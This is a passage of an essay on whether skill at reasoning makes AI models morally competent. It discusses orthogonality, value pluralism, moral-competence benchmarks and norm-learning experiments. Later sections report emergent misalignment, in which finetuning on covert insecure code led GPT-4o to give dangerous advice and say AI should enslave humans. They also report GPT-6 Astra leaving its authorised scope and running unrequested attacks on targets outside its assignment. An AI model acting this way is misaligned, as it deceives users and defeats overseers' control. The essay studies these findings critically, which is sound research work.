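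Reasoning can improve people's moral views, and it clearly does for some. Suppose Carl is outraged by cruelty to dogs but doesn't care what happens to pigs. When a friend asks him what difference between the animals justifies this, he can't find one, and he may start to care about pigs. But he would be just as consistent if he stopped caring about dogs. He can use logic to find the inconsistency, but not to decide which view to give up.

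Mathematicians seldom face this problem, because they mostly agree about their axioms and about what counts as a proof. A machine can therefore get better at mathematics by producing proofs and having a program check them. Nobody has a program that checks whether Carl was right to start caring about pigs. Even if the companions-in-guilt argument shows that moral facts are as real as facts about evidence, it doesn't give us a way to check moral judgments by program.

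The best-known argument against expecting skill at inference to bring moral competence is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A system might be far more intelligent than any human and want only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could learn everything about ethics and use that knowledge only to predict where people would resist it.

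Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed that there might be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. He thought the thesis could still be true, because a system might be very good at finding means to its ends and lack whatever else full rationality requires.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't rule out a strong tendency for intelligence and good conduct to go together in the systems people actually build. Any height can go with any level of skill at basketball, but tall people still have an advantage. To find out whether reasoning and moral competence tend to develop together, we have to look at particular systems and how developers train them.

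In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticised Bostrom's use of the orthogonality thesis. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity combines the thesis with the claim that machines will become superintelligent. Müller and Cannon think the two claims use different notions of intelligence. The superintelligence claim assumes that machines will outdo us at everything because they will have general intelligence, as people do. General intelligence includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given and finds ways to reach it. A system that could never consider whether paperclips were worth making would lack an ability that intelligent people have.

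This criticism seems right about the two notions, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee a good answer. A generally intelligent system could wonder whether paperclips were worth making, read all the moral philosophy ever written, and still decide to keep making them. We would need a further argument to show that it had made a mistake in its reasoning rather than merely cared about different things.

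The distinction also affects how to interpret test scores. A mathematics problem specifies the goal, so a model that solves it has shown instrumental intelligence. The score is little evidence of how well the model would choose between goals, since the test does not involve that choice.

### Moral truths that don't fit together

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that gaps and errors in a language model's training data needn't hold the model back, because true things are connected in a "relatively simple web" that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this probably doesn't hold for moral truths.

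He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show how the web helps. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single cross in it. If you're told that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Truths about the grid overlap, so you can recover a missing one from the others. Overlap also helps to expose errors. A detective may believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, until the story conflicts with something she has checked for herself.

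For this to work, truths must be both consistent and coherent, which for Queloz means they must also support each other. Value pluralists doubt that moral truths are like this. They hold that there are several basic values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict.

Suppose a dying man asks his nurse whether his daughter has forgiven him, and the nurse knows that she hasn't. Honesty and kindness require different answers. This conflict needn't come from any mistake, whereas if two maps disagree about which of two towns is further east, at least one map is wrong, and a surveyor can find out which. Whatever the nurse says, she may regret it afterwards, and pluralists take her regret to show that the value she overrode still applied. An AI model that treated every conflict as a sign of error would discard either honesty or kindness, and so understand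 her situation less well.

The nurse may not face an actual contradiction. "Honesty counts in favour of telling him" and "kindness counts against it" can both be true. Even "she ought to tell him" and "she ought not to tell him" lead to a contradiction only if we also assume that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that people can do whatever they ought to do. Bernard Williams, whose work Queloz relies on heavily, gave up the first assumption. Someone who follows Williams can accept both claims about the nurse and go on drawing inferences, without a contradiction from which classical logic would let them deduce anything at all.

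Queloz's point about coherence is harder to answer. Knowing everything about honesty might tell us very little about mercy, in which case a model couldn't infer missing truths about mercy from truths about honesty. Still, moral truths overlap a little. If it was wrong to read Ann's letters out of curiosity, it was wrong to read Ben's too, unless some other difference matters. A model that is good at comparing cases can therefore extend the judgment about Ann's letters to Ben's, provided that it can identify which differences matter. Utilitarians, who recognise only one basic value, would expect much more overlap. Queloz claims only that moral questions will be harder for models to the extent that pluralists are right.

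He also discusses Kaleido, a model built to represent conflicts between values. Researchers trained it on 218,000 examples of values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 situations. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates 100 considerations, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and scores how relevant each of the rest is and whether it counts for or against the action. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, so a high relevance score means roughly that GPT-4 would have been likely to mention that consideration. The consideration may not be important to the person who has to decide.

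Queloz thinks no model could make that last judgement for someone else. Even if an excellent adviser, human or artificial, tells the nurse that the considerations favour honesty, she still has to decide whether to tell the man. This is true, but it concerns whose decision it is and leaves open whether a model could be competent at making its own decisions.

### Good verdicts and good reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, February 2026) argues that researchers have been measuring moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, when they should measure moral competence, the ability to produce such outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that tells someone to return a lost wallet performs well, but it is competent only if it gives this advice for a morally relevant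 reason, such as that the wallet belongs to somebody else.

A model may only be imitating moral reasoning it has read, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Language models have met the standard dilemmas many times, along with what philosophers wrote about them. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine that interviewed Haas's co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, the proposed remedy is to write new cases designed to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear. In one case, which involves artificial insemination, a man is the half-brother of the child he is raising, as would happen if his own father had donated the sperm. A model that judged the case by its resemblance to incest might condemn it, although nobody in the story has had sex with a relative.

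They also propose changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added but not when Monday becomes Tuesday. If a model changes its verdict for 60 of 100 changes that matter and 60 of 100 that don't, it gets half the cases right without responding to what matters. Wording should make no difference either, yet researchers have seen models give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

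The last difficulty is that norms vary between cultures, so an answer that is correct in one place may be wrong in another. Haas and colleagues want evaluations designed for particular cultures, and May thinks these might require a global effort. He doesn't believe any current system has moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

People would fail some of these tests too, because their verdicts on moral dilemmas also shift with the wording and order of the cases. We don't conclude that people lack moral competence altogether, so it would be unfair to demand perfect stability from a machine. A fairer test would compare how much irrelevant and relevant changes affect its verdicts.

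A study of older models shows why the choice of cases matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. They scored each on five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information was needed. In the first experiment, which used the kind of short ethical story common in earlier studies, the models generally did better than the non-experts. GPT-4o, for example, scored significantly higher than the non-experts on four of the five abilities, according to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*.

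In the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than the non-experts. MINT Research reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to identify the relevant features fell sharply, with a regression coefficient of −0.35.

The question "A treasurer secretly gives a contract to his brother. Is this wrong?" contains only the facts that matter. In a four-page account of a school fair, a similar conflict of interest might appear in one remark by the treasurer that his brother will do the catering, among details about the rain, the bouncy castle and a row over parking. A reader has to notice the remark before she can reason about it. Newer models may be much better at this than GPT-4o was. But the reversal shows that a high score on tidy cases can depend on their writers having already picked out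 the relevant facts.

Many evaluations have this weakness. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers focused on whether models matched human judgements about carefully prepared cases.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same complaint more formally. They define the "moral value problem" as predicting P(j | q, π), the share of a population π that would reach each judgement j on a moral question q. The "moral norm problem" is to take a moral theory T and produce a judgement with a justification r that validly derives it from T's principles and the relevant features of the case.

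A model can solve either problem without solving the other. If 70 per cent of people think it is wrong to break a certain promise, a model that predicts 70 per cent has solved the first problem, even if it cannot explain why they think so. A model that correctly derives from utilitarianism that breaking the promise is right has solved the second, even though most people disagree with its verdict. Kierans and colleagues complain that researchers often measure the first ability and claim to have measured the second. They point out that some of the usual questionnaires measure concern about harm, which is compatible with very different principles. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, whereas a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total.

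Under this definition, inference should help with deriving a verdict from stated principles and stated facts. This is much like proving a theorem, so a model that becomes better at proofs could well become better at it too. GPT-4o's trouble with inferences about what is permitted affected this step. But inference needs the relevant facts as input, and the buried cases suggest that models may not find them. Inference also doesn't determine which T to use, so someone who reasoned flawlessly from JoJo's principles would still approve of torture.

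Poor scores should be interpreted as cautiously as good ones. RIET Lab followed up the argument of Kierans and colleagues with a small benchmark for applying moral principles and tested twelve frontier models on it. The models scored low, but further experiments suggested that much of this was due to the required answer format and the task's framing rather than an inability to reason.

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates the models more highly. It argues that anyone who brings them a moral problem will almost certainly get a more sophisticated and sensible answer than most people would give. It adds that models decide which requests to refuse for millions of users, which itself takes skill at a kind of normative reasoning. Giving strangers good advice about their parents or their jobs is hard, so this is some evidence of competence. But someone who writes down her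 dilemma and asks for advice has usually already picked out what matters, a task that Kilov's second experiment left to the models.

### Learning a community's rules

Wynn and colleagues tested whether models could learn unstated social norms. A newcomer answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two established models. The established models follow a hidden rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". They share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the rule, and otherwise reply only "No response." The researchers used 48 rules, some with made-up words and others about things like length, and chose them to be arbitrary so that a model couldn't rely on norms from its training data.

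A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. The researchers then added a "normative module", an extra step in which a model edits the newcomer's draft to fit the community's rule. One version imitated accepted messages, another first wrote down a guess at the rule, a third compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and a fourth tracked what each established model seemed to believe and expect. These modules helped a great deal, but how much depended on the kind of rule and on the model running the module.

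The results got worse when the established models also had quirks that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's module inferred that every message needed that symbol, a second symbol, and the words "side" and "velmish". In general, models that followed the true rule better also copied more quirks.

Copying everything can be sensible. A guest at a formal dinner who doesn't know which fork to use may imitate everything her neighbour does, even how he folds his napkin, since the extra imitation does her no harm. So Wynn and colleagues gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave the established models long-winded quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer that copied the sonnet could run out of room to follow the rule and answer the question. Most combinations of model and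 module did much worse. The strongest, which used Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its success at following the rule. Children also copy pointless actions, but psychologists have found that they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models are good at mimicry but can't tell which behaviour a group enforces. One kind of debate isn't enough to establish this, especially as the newcomer in the main experiments was Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the established ones were GPT-5-nano. The modules that received only accepted messages were also at a disadvantage, because they had no information about what happened to a message that left something out. Modules that took rejections into account copied somewhat less.

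These failures are at least partly failures of inference. To find the rule, the newcomer has to work out whether a message would still have got an answer without the sonnet, much as a chemist leaves out one ingredient to see whether the reaction still occurs. A model that became better at working out causes should therefore also become better at learning what a group enforces. This is the most plausible case of carry-over, but it leads only to the kind of competence that JoJo has. A newcomer that learned to say "brimble" perfectly would have found out what gets it an answer, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could object to a cruel rule.

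### Do better mathematicians behave better?

If reasoning skill carried over to morality in general, models with higher scores in mathematics should also have higher scores in moral reasoning. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues tested this with *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about the scenarios should include or avoid, such as mentioning a particular person's interests. A model's score depends on which criteria its reasoning meets. Chiu and colleagues found that results on existing tests of mathematics, coding and science didn't predict a model's score on *MoReBench*.

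This is evidence that skill at inference doesn't simply carry over to moral competence, though it is weaker than it sounds. Kierans and colleagues object that the scoring can reward listing a consideration without using it, and that a correction for length favours short answers that meet the criteria but hide most of their reasoning. Even a real connection with mathematics would be hard to see if the moral scores are unreliable, or if all the models were so good at mathematics that their scores barely differed. Similarly, height doesn't predict much about success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

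Training experiments give some evidence that different kinds of competence are connected inside a model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

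When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, this effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, so bad code alone can't have caused the change. The model probably learned what sort of assistant would sabotage a user's program, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. If so, a model's conduct in one narrow area can affect how it treats people in general. But this connects two kinds of conduct, and doesn't show that making a model better at coding makes it kinder.

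Training models on wrong mathematics is a useful test because a wrong sum is a failure of reasoning with no obvious victim, but the results conflict. In *Assessing Domain-Level Susceptibility to Emergent Misalignment from Narrow Finetuning* (2026), Mishra and colleagues trained models on bad material from 11 areas. Models trained on incorrect answers to mathematics problems gave misaligned answers 0 per cent of the time, while those trained on trivia about gory films did so in up to 87.67 per cent of cases. But in *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found that training smaller models on flawed mathematical reasoning could make them express more malice in unrelated conversations.

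The two teams used different models, training data and measures, which may account for the difference. The apparent reason for the mistakes may also matter. A pupil who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 has probably slipped. A tutor who confidently teaches a false method seems either incompetent or malicious, and a model trained on such lessons might pick up either trait. Whatever the explanation, a model that learns to reason badly doesn't always learn to behave badly, so we can't assume that learning to reason well will make a model behave well.

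Recent models have shown great mathematical skill but less reliable respect for limits. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to act in, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

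These results come from two different models, so they can't show that one system was both brilliant at mathematics and bad at respecting limits. A test of GPT-6 Astra itself is more relevant. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes a trial of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber-security filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

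The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent may reflect the newer model's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to exceed its instructions. An attack counts as completed only if it works, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have tried as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed more. Suppose each model tried in 40 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have succeeded in about one attempt in six and GPT-6 Astra in nearly three out of four, and the whole difference would come from skill. To compare how well the two models respected the limits of their task, we would need to know how often each tried.
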